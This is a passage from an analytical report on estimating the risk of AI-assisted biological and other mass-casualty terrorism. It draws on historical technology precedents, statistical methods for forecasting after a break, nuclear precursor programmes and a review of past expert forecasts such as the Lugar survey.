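| Nuclear weapons | Enormous | High, for states | Very high | Poor for most groups | Tight |
| Dynamite | Low | High | Low | Good | Loose at first |
| Gene synthesis of viruses | Moderate and falling | Uncertain | High | Poor for most groups | Partial |
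| Consumer drones | Low | High | Low | Good | Loose |
| Printed guns | Low | Poor at first | Moderate | Good, but ordinary guns do the same job | Loose |

Attackers quickly made heavy use of the two technologies that do well in every column. Printed guns are cheap and hard to control, but they were unreliable and offered little that other guns did not. Nuclear weapons and gene synthesis do badly on skill, fit and materials, so we cannot tell from these cases which of the three obstacles kept terrorists away. This matters because AI might greatly reduce the skill an attacker needs, but it does not supply materials or change what most groups want. The long delay in misuse of gene synthesis could therefore end soon if lack of skill was the obstacle that mattered, but it could continue if poor fit was.

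The lists also don't distinguish weapons from ordinary goods. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, the political scientist Deborah Avant points out that almost all of Cronin's criteria also make a technology useful for good purposes. Phones and kitchen appliances are also cheap, simple and easy to carry. A forecaster can use such a list to rule out an expensive, unreliable weapon, but not to predict which of many cheap, reliable products terrorists will use next.

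Terrorists have often used technology in ways that nobody expected. Glazzard and colleagues give the example of the Memopark, a Swiss pocket timer that reminded drivers when their parking was about to expire. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA began using it in bombs because it was cheap and dependable.

### Why terrorist groups are cautious

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian explain why terrorist groups are usually conservative about weapons. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and time, embarrasses the group and may expose it to the police. Testing a new weapon also takes secrecy and technical staff that most groups lack. The old methods work, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups usually wait until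 a technology is commercially available or until states and companies have shown that it works. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Glazzard and colleagues distinguish between terrorists' use of technology to communicate and their use of it to attack. Terrorists want an audience, so they took up newspapers in the nineteenth century, television in the twentieth and social media in the twenty-first soon after each appeared. For attacks, they have mostly used whatever was at hand, cheap and easy. If AI followed this pattern, terrorists would adopt it quickly for propaganda and slowly for weapons development, so rapid adoption for propaganda would be poor evidence that they would soon use it to develop weapons.

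Glazzard and colleagues describe a predicted wave of misuse that never came. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack "from a few key strokes on the computer". Computers were cheap, widely available and familiar to many militants, but Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Cyberattacks require few materials, so control of materials can't explain the lack of such attacks. Terrorists may have lacked the skill, or may have found that a frozen computer network frightens people less than a bomb.

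The two assessments are less independent than they look, because Byman and Subrahmanian quote Glazzard and colleagues to support their view that fears about AI often rest on speculation. Some of the evidence also went out of date quickly. In May 2026 Glazzard and colleagues cited an unpublished paper by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who found that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI. Antonia Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members, published two months later, showed that some had already used it to design explosives. Byman and Subrahmanian mention a November 2025 bombing in Delhi in which, according to Indian investigators, the main suspect had consulted ChatGPT about making a weapon. These cases fit the general pattern, since the attackers used a common commercial tool to help with a familiar kind of weapon. But they also suggest that attackers were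 getting this kind of help within two or three years of ChatGPT's release.

A larger problem is that both assessments describe typical terrorists, while a catastrophe would need only one unusual group. An average over hundreds of ordinary groups can show how most attacks will look next year, but it is a poor guide to the rare group that behaves differently. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was nothing like the cautious groups that Byman and Subrahmanian describe. They accept this, and think nihilistic individuals and cults that want mass death are a bigger danger than groups with supporters to protect. Broekaert and Clarke, who studied innovation by the Islamic State, similarly find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes more likely cases, such as propaganda, only moderately worse.

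The historian Randall Law takes a less cautious view in his introduction to the roundtable, where he calls AI, drones and 3D printers this century's equivalents of dynamite. Cronin's distinction between open and closed technologies explains much of the disagreement. Dynamite was open because anyone could buy it, while nuclear weapons were closed because states kept them to themselves. AI advice is open, but making a biological weapon also requires laboratories and materials, which are harder to access. Whether AI-assisted biological attacks will follow the pattern of dynamite or of nuclear weapons therefore depends on whether most attackers are stopped by a lack of knowledge or by a lack of laboratories and materials.

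### How often technology jumps

These precedents concern what happens after a jump. The largest study of how often jumps happen is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts last substantially updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years early a result arrived compared with the previous trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. Catching up to the trend does not count as a jump. AI Impacts (2019) explains that if nothing happens for a century and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the measure has only returned to its previous trend.

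The researchers call a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if it departs clearly from a well-established trend. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies and finds big jumps in 12. Its author guesses that about four of those 12, or 8 percent of all 50, would count as large and robust on closer study, and suspects that even this is too high.

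Of the five precedents, only nuclear weapons are on AI Impacts' list of ten. Grace reports that explosives had improved over roughly a thousand years from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress, but finds no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

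Dynamite was part of that slow thousand-year improvement, yet non-state attackers have used it in hundreds of bombings and have never used a nuclear weapon. In these two cases, the size of the technical jump predicted misuse poorly, while price and ease of access predicted it much better. A forecaster who watches only for AI systems that set records in biology could miss the more important moment when an older ability becomes cheap and dependable.

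Several of the ten jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. As Grace explains, aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly across nonstop. The record speed then jumped about fourfold. Someone could have predicted this by tracking the range of aircraft, but not by tracking only Atlantic crossings. Similarly, a forecaster who counts only successful attacks would miss capabilities that are improving but have not yet made a successful attack possible.

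### What range of outcomes the precedents support

None of the five technologies has led to a non-state attack that killed a thousand people. If each counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a one in seven chance that the next such technology will lead to one at some point. The exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound on that chance of 45 percent. Five cases are too few for a more precise estimate, and they cover very different lengths of time, from about 13 years for printed guns to 159 for dynamite.

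The way people choose such cases also makes adoption look more common than it is. Dynamite and drones are famous because attackers used them, while hardly anyone studies the cheap, widely sold technologies that terrorists ignored. Cronin's choice of dynamite and the AK-47 rifle as her two main cases similarly puzzled Avant, who saw no explanation of why Cronin had left out other small arms. This selection problem affects the count of mass-casualty attacks less, because an attack that killed thousands would be famous. A wider search would therefore mostly add technologies without such an attack and bring the estimate below one in seven.

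Differences between AI and the earlier technologies could push the estimate back up. Dynamite spread only as fast as companies built factories, and governments could regulate its sale. An AI model can reach users in most countries on the day of its release, and improved versions follow within months. Four of the five technologies were themselves weapons, materials or equipment, and even a printed gun needs a printer and ammunition. AI supplies none of the physical things that a biological attack requires, so it cannot by itself equip an attacker as dynamite equipped a bomber. But it may help people use materials and equipment they can already get, and none of the five cases tested the effect of such help alone.

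The delay before non-state use ranged from about five years for drones to 14 for dynamite, and there has been no non-state use of nuclear weapons after 81 years. At the low end, the rate of biological attacks would not change for decades. At the high end, it would rise roughly as much as the rate of Mexican drone attacks, which became 47 times as frequent in two years. The START database records 0.8 biological attacks or attempts a year, so the same increase would bring the rate to about 37. That would be surprising among scattered lone attackers, since the cartels had money, organisation and a war to fight, but the precedents don't exclude it.

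The range does not cover how many attempts would succeed. The forecaster has to estimate that from other evidence, because dynamite and drones worked for most people who obtained them, while most attempts to use biological weapons have failed.

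## Estimating a rate after a break

A forecaster who thinks AI has changed the rate of biological attacks still has to estimate next year's rate. Statisticians and economists have several methods for estimating a rate after a break, but they designed most of them for data with many events, such as inflation figures or accident counts. Some fail when the record contains no events.

### Discounting old data

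The simplest method gives old years less weight. The forecaster chooses a discount factor, such as 0.95, and counts the latest year in full, the year before as 0.95 of a year, the one before that as 0.95², and so on. The 80 years without a deliberate epidemic then add up to about 20 years of exposure, and the Jeffreys estimate rises from 0.6 to 2.5 percent a year.

| Discount factor | Years of exposure left | Jeffreys estimate, per year |
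|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 80 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 55 | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5% |
| Last three years only | 3 | 17% |

The last row takes discounting to its limit by using only observations from after the break, an approach described in *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), which examines why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021. A few years of inflation data are informative because figures arrive every month, but three years without an epidemic contain almost no information, so the 17 percent comes almost entirely from the prior.

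Discounting an empty record always raises the estimated rate, even if the forecaster distrusts the old data because police have become much better at stopping plots. The forecaster also can't use an empty record to choose the discount factor. If there were many past events, they could check which factor would have best predicted past years, but with no events the lowest rate always predicts best, so the check would always lead to no discounting.

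It makes more sense to discount only the part of the rate that has probably changed, such as the chance of success, and to leave the count of attempts at full weight.

### Change-point models

A change-point model estimates when the rate changed as well as how much. *Bayesian Computing in the Undergraduate Statistics Curriculum* (2020) gives a simple version for the yearly number of named storms, with one Poisson rate up to year *M* and another afterwards. The forecaster supplies priors for both rates and for *M*, and the model gives a probability for each possible year of the change and a range for each rate.

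*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) presents a method that updates the estimate as each new observation arrives. One of its tests uses coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962 that killed at least ten men. The method requires a prior for the explosion rate and a typical gap between changes in that rate, which the researchers set at 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. They marked the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on their chart, but the calculation uses only the dates of explosions, so it cannot show whether the law caused a change.

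A gradual trend can look like a sudden break if the forecaster tests only for breaks. *Multiple change-point Poisson model for threshold exceedances of air pollution concentrations* (2010) therefore compares three models: a constant rate, a steadily falling rate and a rate with one step. It uses Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another.

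With no events, a change-point model mostly reproduces its own assumptions. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) has a version in which the old rate is known and a multiplier *s* applies from the break onwards. If *s* has a gamma prior with settings *u* and *v*, its average after the break is

(*u* + *k*) / (*v* + *W*)

where *k* is the number of events since the break and *W* is the number that the old rate would have led us to expect. Suppose the old rate is 0.15 percent a year and the forecaster expects a sevenfold increase (*u* = 1, *v* = 1/7). After three quiet years, *W* is only 0.0045, and the average multiplier has slipped from 7 to 6.8. Even 80 quiet years would bring it down only to 3.8. One epidemic in the first three years would double it to almost 14.

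The START database has 593 events, enough to fit a change-point model, which would probably show a fall in their rate after about 2000. That would be useful evidence about how often people pursue CBRN weapons in general, but most of the events are not biological and hardly any could have led to an epidemic.

### Correcting for a shift in level

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have spent decades studying forecasts that go wrong after a break. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, assume that economists forecast with models that are wrong in ways they don't know about. An imperfect model can still forecast well. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, attribute forecast failure mainly to location shifts, which are changes in the average level of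 whatever the model predicts.

A well-known remedy for a break is intercept correction, which *Seeing into the Future* describes as adding a recent forecast error to put the forecast "back on track". If a model predicted 10 plots last year and police found 16, the forecaster adds 6 to this year's prediction. This works well if the underlying rate has changed, but if last year was a fluke, the correction carries it into the next forecast. *postshock* (2026), which introduces software for forecasting after shocks, cites a 1996 result by Clements and Hendry that such corrections can reduce bias but may increase the variance of the errors.

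Differencing involves a similar trade-off. The forecaster predicts the change from the latest value instead of assuming a return to the old average. *Forecasting* (2020) explains that this removes the part of the model most exposed to shifts but makes individual forecasts noisier.

Corrections can also make forecasts worse when errors in one period barely predict errors in the next. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulates breaks in which persistence changes halfway through the data. Two types of correction made the mean squared error after the break 11 and 21 percent larger when persistence fell, but 45 and 38 percent smaller when it rose.

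Intercept correction gives an absurd answer for catastrophic attacks. A forecaster who expected 0.006 epidemics last year and saw none was wrong by −0.006. Adding that error to the same forecast this year brings it to zero.

One way around this is to estimate the size of the shift from another episode. *Who Saw It Coming?* corrects forecasts of the 2021 inflation using forecast errors from the 1970s, and describes its choice of 1978–1979 as the reference period as somewhat arbitrary. A second version depends less on that choice because it averages the errors over many starting dates. *postshock* uses several comparable shocks, which it calls donors. For AI and weapons, the donors might be earlier technologies, but these range from gene synthesis, with no known attacks, to cartel drones, and averaging them would hide how much they differ.

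### Mixing the old rate and a new one

A mixture allows for a break that may or may not have happened. The forecaster needs the old rate, the rate if there has been a jump, and the probability of the jump, which usually has to come from expert judgement. Righetti's model of lone attackers supplies the two rates here, 0.15 and 1.05 percent a year. If the chance that the higher one now applies is 30 percent, the expected rate is

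0.7 × 0.15% + 0.3 × 1.05% = 0.105% + 0.315% = 0.42%

Three quarters of the total comes from a jump that the forecaster thinks probably hasn't happened.

| Probability of the jump | Expected rate, per year | Share from the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.24% | 44% |
| 30% | 0.42% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.60% | 88% |
| 90% | 0.96% | 98% |

More research on the old rate therefore has limited value. If the old rate turned out to be 0.3 percent and the higher rate stayed at 1.05 percent, the expected rate would rise only from 0.42 to about 0.53 percent. Doubling the probability of the jump would raise it to 0.69 percent.

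A single epidemic would raise the probability of the jump from 30 to 75 percent, because three quarters of the expected rate comes from the jump. The expected rate would almost double, to 0.83 percent a year.

Mixtures are very sensitive to unlikely but extreme possibilities. A 1 percent chance that the rate had risen to 30 percent a year would add 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, nearly as much as the 30 percent chance of a sevenfold increase. Anyone who adds such a possibility has to defend both its probability and its rate, because their product could make up most of the estimate.

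### When no single prior is defensible

When nobody can justify putting the probability of a jump at 30 percent rather than 10 or 50, the forecaster can repeat the calculation for every combination of inputs that a reasonable person might choose. If the probability of a jump lies between 5 and 60 percent and the new rate between 0.3 and 3 percent a year, the expected rate lies between 0.16 and 1.9 percent a year.

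This range shows how far the best estimates of several reasonable people would differ, whereas a credible interval describes how uncertain one person is about the rate.

Some decisions can be made despite a twelvefold range. Suppose an epidemic would kill a million people (an invented figure) and a safeguard would halve the risk. The safeguard would save an average of about 800 lives a year at the low end of the range and 9,300 at the high end. A government that would accept its cost to save 500 lives a year should adopt it whichever estimate is right. If the government would accept the cost only to save 3,000 lives a year, officials would have to choose an estimate within the range.

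The method helps little when the range of views is too wide. If the range includes both certainty that there was a jump and certainty that there was none, it can never narrow, because no evidence moves someone who is certain. Leaving out those extremes is itself a judgement about which views are reasonable.

### Why waiting for catastrophes takes too long

Future quiet years would separate the two rates as slowly as the 80 since 1945 have. A run of *t* quiet years favours the lower rate by a factor of e^(0.009*t*). For that factor to reach ten,

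*t* = ln 10 / 0.009 ≈ 256 years

A forecaster who starts with a 30 percent probability of a jump would still put it at 28 percent after ten years without a catastrophe. By then, AI systems would have changed many times, and so would the rate the forecaster was trying to estimate.

Precursors can speed this up considerably. These are lesser events, such as foiled plots, that are more frequent than the catastrophe and informative about it. Suppose they are 100 times as frequent as epidemics under both hypotheses. The two rates become 0.15 and 1.05 a year, so about two and a half years (ln 10 / 0.9) without a precursor would shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. Each precursor that occurs multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by seven.

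| Precursors in two and a half years | What the count favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lower rate, by 10 to 1 |
| 1 | Lower rate, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | Higher rate, by 5 to 1 |
| 3 | Higher rate, by 34 to 1 |

Nobody has measured the ratio of precursors to epidemics, but a ratio of 100 to 1 is plausible. START records 26 successful attempts to acquire a biological agent in 35 years, a rate about 500 times the lower epidemic rate. Righetti's much narrower count, of attempts by people with science degrees, gives a rate about 45 times the same epidemic rate.

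The calculation works only if the precursor comes after the step that AI makes easier. If AI makes attempts seven times as likely to succeed but no more common, foiled plots will be equally frequent under both hypotheses, so counting them won't help the forecaster detect the jump. If AI helps with laboratory work, a useful precursor might be the discovery that someone without specialist training has a working agent.

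### How nuclear regulators use precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor programme since 1979. Reactor operators must report certain faults and incidents, and NRC staff look for those that brought a plant closer to core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two ways of scoring them. For an event that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, staff calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. When safety equipment is out of order but nothing else happens, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

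An equipment fault counts as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. The threshold can be higher for events that could start an accident, which keeps routine shutdowns out of the count. The NRC calls a precursor important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000. *Final ASP Analysis* (Hunter, 2025) scores a relief valve that failed to open at the South Texas plant at about three in a million.

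Most reports turn out to be harmless. According to Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, staff received 165 reports in 2024, dismissed 141 after a first screening and analysed the other 24. Nine were precursors, and inspectors found a tenth that no operator had reported in this way. There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. A simple count would have given those two the same weight as the relief valve event.

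Trends are hard to see even with 74 precursors. Emergency diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years of the period, equalling the highest three-year total in the programme's history, but the ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

The equivalents for biological attacks would cover different parts of the path to an attack.

| Possible precursor | What a rise might mean | Main weakness |
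|---|---|---|
| Plots that police or intelligence services discover | More people are trying | The count depends on policing and secrecy |
| Orders that DNA companies refuse on security grounds | More people are seeking materials | Many customers may be legitimate researchers |
| Accounts that AI developers close over weapons-related requests | More people are seeking help from AI | The count depends on how closely developers look |
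| Non-specialists who obtain a working agent | Lack of training is stopping fewer people | Cases are rare and may stay secret |
| Attacks with agents that do not spread | More people are willing and able to use biological agents | Most involve toxins, which require different skills |

The NRC's engineers have a detailed model of each plant, which lets them estimate the probability of core damage when a generator fails. Nobody has a comparable model of a terrorist plot. An analyst could guess that there are ten plots a year and that each has a 0.01 percent chance of ending in an epidemic, for a total of 0.1 percent a year. But the 0.01 percent would be as hard to defend as a direct guess at the total.

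The other advantage is compulsory reporting, which the United States generally lacks for foiled ideological plots. If one precursor in ten became public, it would take about 26 years without a public case to favour the lower rate by ten to one, instead of two and a half. A confidential register that all agencies had to use could therefore help forecasters a great deal, even if the public never saw individual cases.

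### The peso problem

Financial economists use the term "peso problem" for forecasts that look wrong because the event behind them has not happened yet. The name comes from Mexico, where peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits for years although the exchange rate stayed fixed. Investors seemed to be repeatedly wrong to expect a devaluation, until Mexico devalued the peso in 1976 (Meza, *The History of Mexico*).

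*Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) uses "peso problem" to mean the effect on inference of unlikely events that do not occur in the sample. Suppose a currency has a 5 percent chance each year of losing 40 percent of its value. Investors would want about two percentage points of extra interest to cover the risk. There is a 60 percent chance of ten years without a devaluation, and an economist who studied only those years would conclude that investors had been too pessimistic every year.

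Lewis (1991), in *Was there a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, examines a period when the expected change eventually came. The US Federal Reserve let interest rates fluctuate widely from October 1979, and the average one-month rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 7.6 percent in the mid-1970s. Traders seemed to doubt that the policy could last, and the Fed abandoned it in 1982. Lewis models their forecasts in the same way as the mixture above, averaging what they expected under the old and new policies, weighted by the probability of a switch.

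Someone who puts the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1.05 percent a year is in much the same position as those investors. Even if that figure is right, there is a 90 percent chance of no such epidemic in the next ten years. A decade without one would therefore be very little evidence for or against the forecast.

Economists have tried to fill the gap with data from elsewhere. Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001), in *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*, noted that short-term American interest rates in their sample peaked at 16.3 percent, while Italy, Japan and Australia had all seen rates above 19 percent. They pooled data from seven countries and assumed that the rates in all seven came from the same distribution. The pooled data weakened the evidence against the standard theory of interest rates but did not fully explain the American data. A forecaster who uses chemical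 attacks or earlier technologies to estimate an AI-era rate for biological attacks makes a similar assumption, with less reason to think the cases are alike.

### Does a claimed break justify any number?

Sceptics can fairly object that once someone declares the old record obsolete, they can choose any new rate they like. Three years without an epidemic would not rule out even a high rate, since the chance of such a run is 74 percent at a rate of 10 percent a year and 41 percent at 30 percent a year.

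Finance has the same difficulty with models that explain asset prices by the fear of rare disasters. *Measuring the “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models* (Chen, Dou and Kogan, 2017) uses "dark matter" to mean assumptions that are hard to measure directly but strongly affect the results. Economists commonly defend these assumptions because the data do not reject them and they help explain prices. In *Measuring “Dark Matter” in Asset Pricing Models* (Chen, Dou and Kogan, 2024), a high score on a formal measure of dark matter indicates that tests have little power to refute a model and that the model is likely to predict new data poorly.

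Burnside and colleagues faced this objection in their work on the carry trade, in which investors borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in currencies with high ones. They concede that they could always choose values for the unseen event that would explain the profits. So they made a separate estimate of one of those values from stock-market data, and it was close to the first. Someone who claims a break in the rate of attacks needs a similar check against evidence not used to make the claim.

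Anyone making the claim should at a minimum name a mechanism, state the size of its effect and specify which observations would count against it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do some of this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate the risk without AI, choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, and have experts judge how each indicator changes the parts of the risk. They say analysts can easily review such a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no effect. That works for cyberattacks, their main example. But yearly damage from biological attacks is normally zero whether the model is right or wrong, so analysts have to test the mechanism or precursors instead.

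The claim of a sevenfold jump can meet these conditions. Righetti names a mechanism, AI help that lets more science graduates complete the laboratory work, and states the size of its effect. The claim would be weakened by a trial in which graduates did no better with AI than without it, or by several years of reliable reporting in which no non-specialist obtained a working agent. If such a trial result were ten times as likely without a jump as with one, the probability of the jump would fall from 30 to 4 percent, and the expected rate from 0.42 to 0.19 percent a year. Someone who says only that AI has changed everything, so the risk might be 10 percent, has given no reason for that number and named no result that would lower it.

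## Expert forecasts of attacks and how they turned out

If the probability of a jump in capability has to come from experts, how accurate they have been matters. They have estimated the chance of attacks with weapons of mass destruction for decades, and the deadlines on many of their forecasts have passed.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a survey to 132 security specialists. Eighty-five replied, including a former defence secretary and a former CIA director. They estimated the probability of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world.

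| Attack | Five years, mean | Five years, median | Ten years, mean | Ten years, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

Answers to all four ten-year questions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The mean answers to the nuclear, biological and chemical questions are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

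Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and found that none of these attacks had occurred. That finding depends a little on definitions, because Lugar asked about "numerous fatalities" without giving a number. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs killed people, but the blast killed them, not the chlorine, and Syria's government carried out the sarin attacks there.

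Lugar had called a biological attack slightly more likely than a nuclear one over five years, and a chemical attack less likely than a biological one over ten, but the reviewers also found that neither difference was statistically significant. Their test can miss real differences, because it treats each average as if it came from yes-or-no answers, which overstates how much the answers varied. It found no significant difference even between the five-year and ten-year averages. When the reviewers reconstructed 651 individual answers from Lugar's charts, the ten-year answers were significantly higher, but the type of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8 percent of the variation. Most of the rest was presumably disagreement between experts.

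About 12 percent of the answers fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with about 4 percent in each of the neighboring ranges. Many people probably wrote 50, which can mean either an even chance or "no idea". If some meant "no idea", the averages are high partly because those people didn't know what to answer, rather than because they were alarmed.

Booker and colleagues criticize the survey's design more harshly. Lugar and his staff chose people they knew. Nearly all the respondents answered nearly all the questions, though hardly anyone could have been an expert on everything from nuclear smuggling to biology. Lugar and his staff didn't ask them for their reasons or for a range around each figure, so we can't tell why one person wrote 5 percent and another 90.

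Lugar warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Of 119 later documents that cited it, only 14 openly criticised its methods. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list these documents in an appendix, and some of them misstate what the survey's figures meant. One academic paper applied the 29.2 percent to a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question covered the whole world. A news item reported a 70 percent chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years, but Lugar had given 70 percent as the combined risk of all four kinds of attack.

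He did not explain that figure or the 50 percent he gave for five years, and the reviewers could not reproduce either number. Treating the four attacks as independent and combining the medians gives 67 percent for ten years and 48 percent for five, so he may have calculated his figures this way and rounded up.

### What the quiet years show

If the ten-year means were right and the events were independent, the chance of no nuclear, biological or chemical attack was

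(1 − 0.292) × (1 − 0.326) × (1 − 0.305) = 0.33

Even if the forecasts were right, there was a one-in-three chance of such good luck, so it hardly refutes them. The table extends the same rates to twenty years, although Lugar asked about attacks only for the first ten. It also includes a hypothetical sceptic who gives each kind of attack a 1 percent chance per decade.

| Forecast | No nuclear, biological or chemical attack in ten years | The same, in twenty years | No attack of any of the four kinds in twenty years |
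|---|---|---|---|
| Survey means | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Survey medians | 54% | 30% | 11% |
| Sceptic | 97% | 94% | 92% |

The lack of nuclear, biological and chemical attacks favoured the sceptic over the survey means by about three to one after ten years and almost nine to one after twenty. The survey medians fit the record better. Treating the attacks as independent also makes the test look stricter than it is. A world with a rich, skilled terrorist group and poorly guarded materials would be at higher risk of every kind of attack, so the attacks would tend to occur together or not at all. In the extreme case where the less likely attacks could happen only alongside the most likely one, the chance of ten years without an attack would be 67 percent instead of 33.

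Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly. They calculate that the five-year averages implied a roughly even chance of each kind of attack not happening in fifteen years, and compare this to flipping a coin. But the absence of attacks is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave it even odds. In their own illustration, combining the survey answers with the absence of attacks lowered the ten-year nuclear estimate only from 29.2 to 23.2 percent.

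Some respondents did much worse. Anyone who answered 100 percent was wrong. Someone who gave 90 percent to each of the nuclear, biological and chemical attacks left a one in a thousand chance that none would happen, assuming the three were independent.

### New nuclear states

Lugar also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answer was two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty, and one respondent expected 50 within twenty. Only North Korea has arguably acquired them since. It first tested one in 2006, but it may not count because it had announced in February 2005 that it already had nuclear weapons.

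These forecasts failed much more clearly than the attack forecasts did. If the expected number had been four, the chance of seeing one or none would have been about 9 percent. If it had been six in twenty years, the chance would have been under 2 percent. Eight states had followed the United States in the sixty years before the survey, and that base rate of 1.3 per decade was a better predictor.

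The experts expected several new nuclear states and at most one attack of each kind, so errors in their forecasts would show up sooner for new states than for attacks. The evidence on new states is good, and it shows that the experts were too pessimistic about them. This is some reason to suspect they were also too pessimistic about attacks, although a country's decision to build a bomb has little in common with a terrorist's decision to use one.

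### Warnings and a wager

Other forecasts from the same years were just as alarming. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrote in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not if the world stayed on its current path. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress wrote that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless governments acted decisively.

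No nuclear attack took place. Whether the commission was wrong depends on what it meant by a weapon of mass destruction. In April 2013, someone mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator. US law counts toxins as weapons of mass destruction, but few readers in 2008 would have imagined an attack so small.

"More likely than not" can mean anything from 51 to 99 percent. If Allison meant 51 percent and was right, there was still a 49 percent chance of no attack. Both warnings also applied only if governments did too little to prevent an attack. Governments did spend more on securing nuclear material, but nobody had specified in advance how much action would be enough to lower the odds. The three forecasts were not independent, because Allison was one of Lugar's 85 respondents and a member of the 2008 commission.

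The British astronomer Martin Rees was more precise. He predicted that bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident) would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017. Covid-19 easily met the conditions on timing and numbers. There is no good evidence that anyone released the virus deliberately, so the bet depends on whether it escaped from a laboratory, which would make Rees right, or spread naturally from animals. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about this, so even a forecast this precise can be impossible to score in a way everyone accepts.

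### Do experts exaggerate?

When the Lugar survey came out, the journalist Carl Bialik argued in the Wall Street Journal that arms experts naturally overstate risk, because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argued in 2011 that biases can distort assessments of CBRN terrorism in both directions. A recent attack makes another seem likely, and Lugar's respondents answered about three years after the anthrax letters. A long quiet period, or a lack of precedent, can make people treat a real risk as zero.

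Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested the charge of exaggeration in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked 47 people in total, 15 of them specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation, whether particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022. By then, India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea had in 2006.

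The researchers used the Brier score, which is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The specialists averaged 0.034 and the others, well-educated generalists, averaged 0.057. Both groups overestimated proliferation, but the specialists did so less. When specialists put a country's chances above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists. The specialists' lower rate of false alarms counts against Bialik's argument. Expertise gave no advantage, however, on a second set of questions about which countries' borders would change.

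Tetlock's specialists forecast for one named country at a time, while Lugar's respondents had to estimate a total. Respondents can easily say "four" without listing the four, which may be part of the reason Lugar's respondents did so badly.

Most forecasters also adjusted too little for longer periods, giving lower probabilities than a constant rate implies. At a constant rate, a 10 percent chance in five years becomes about 41 percent in 25 years. Lugar's respondents made the same error on a smaller scale. Their five-year mean for a chemical attack implies 36 percent over ten years, but they gave 30.5 percent.

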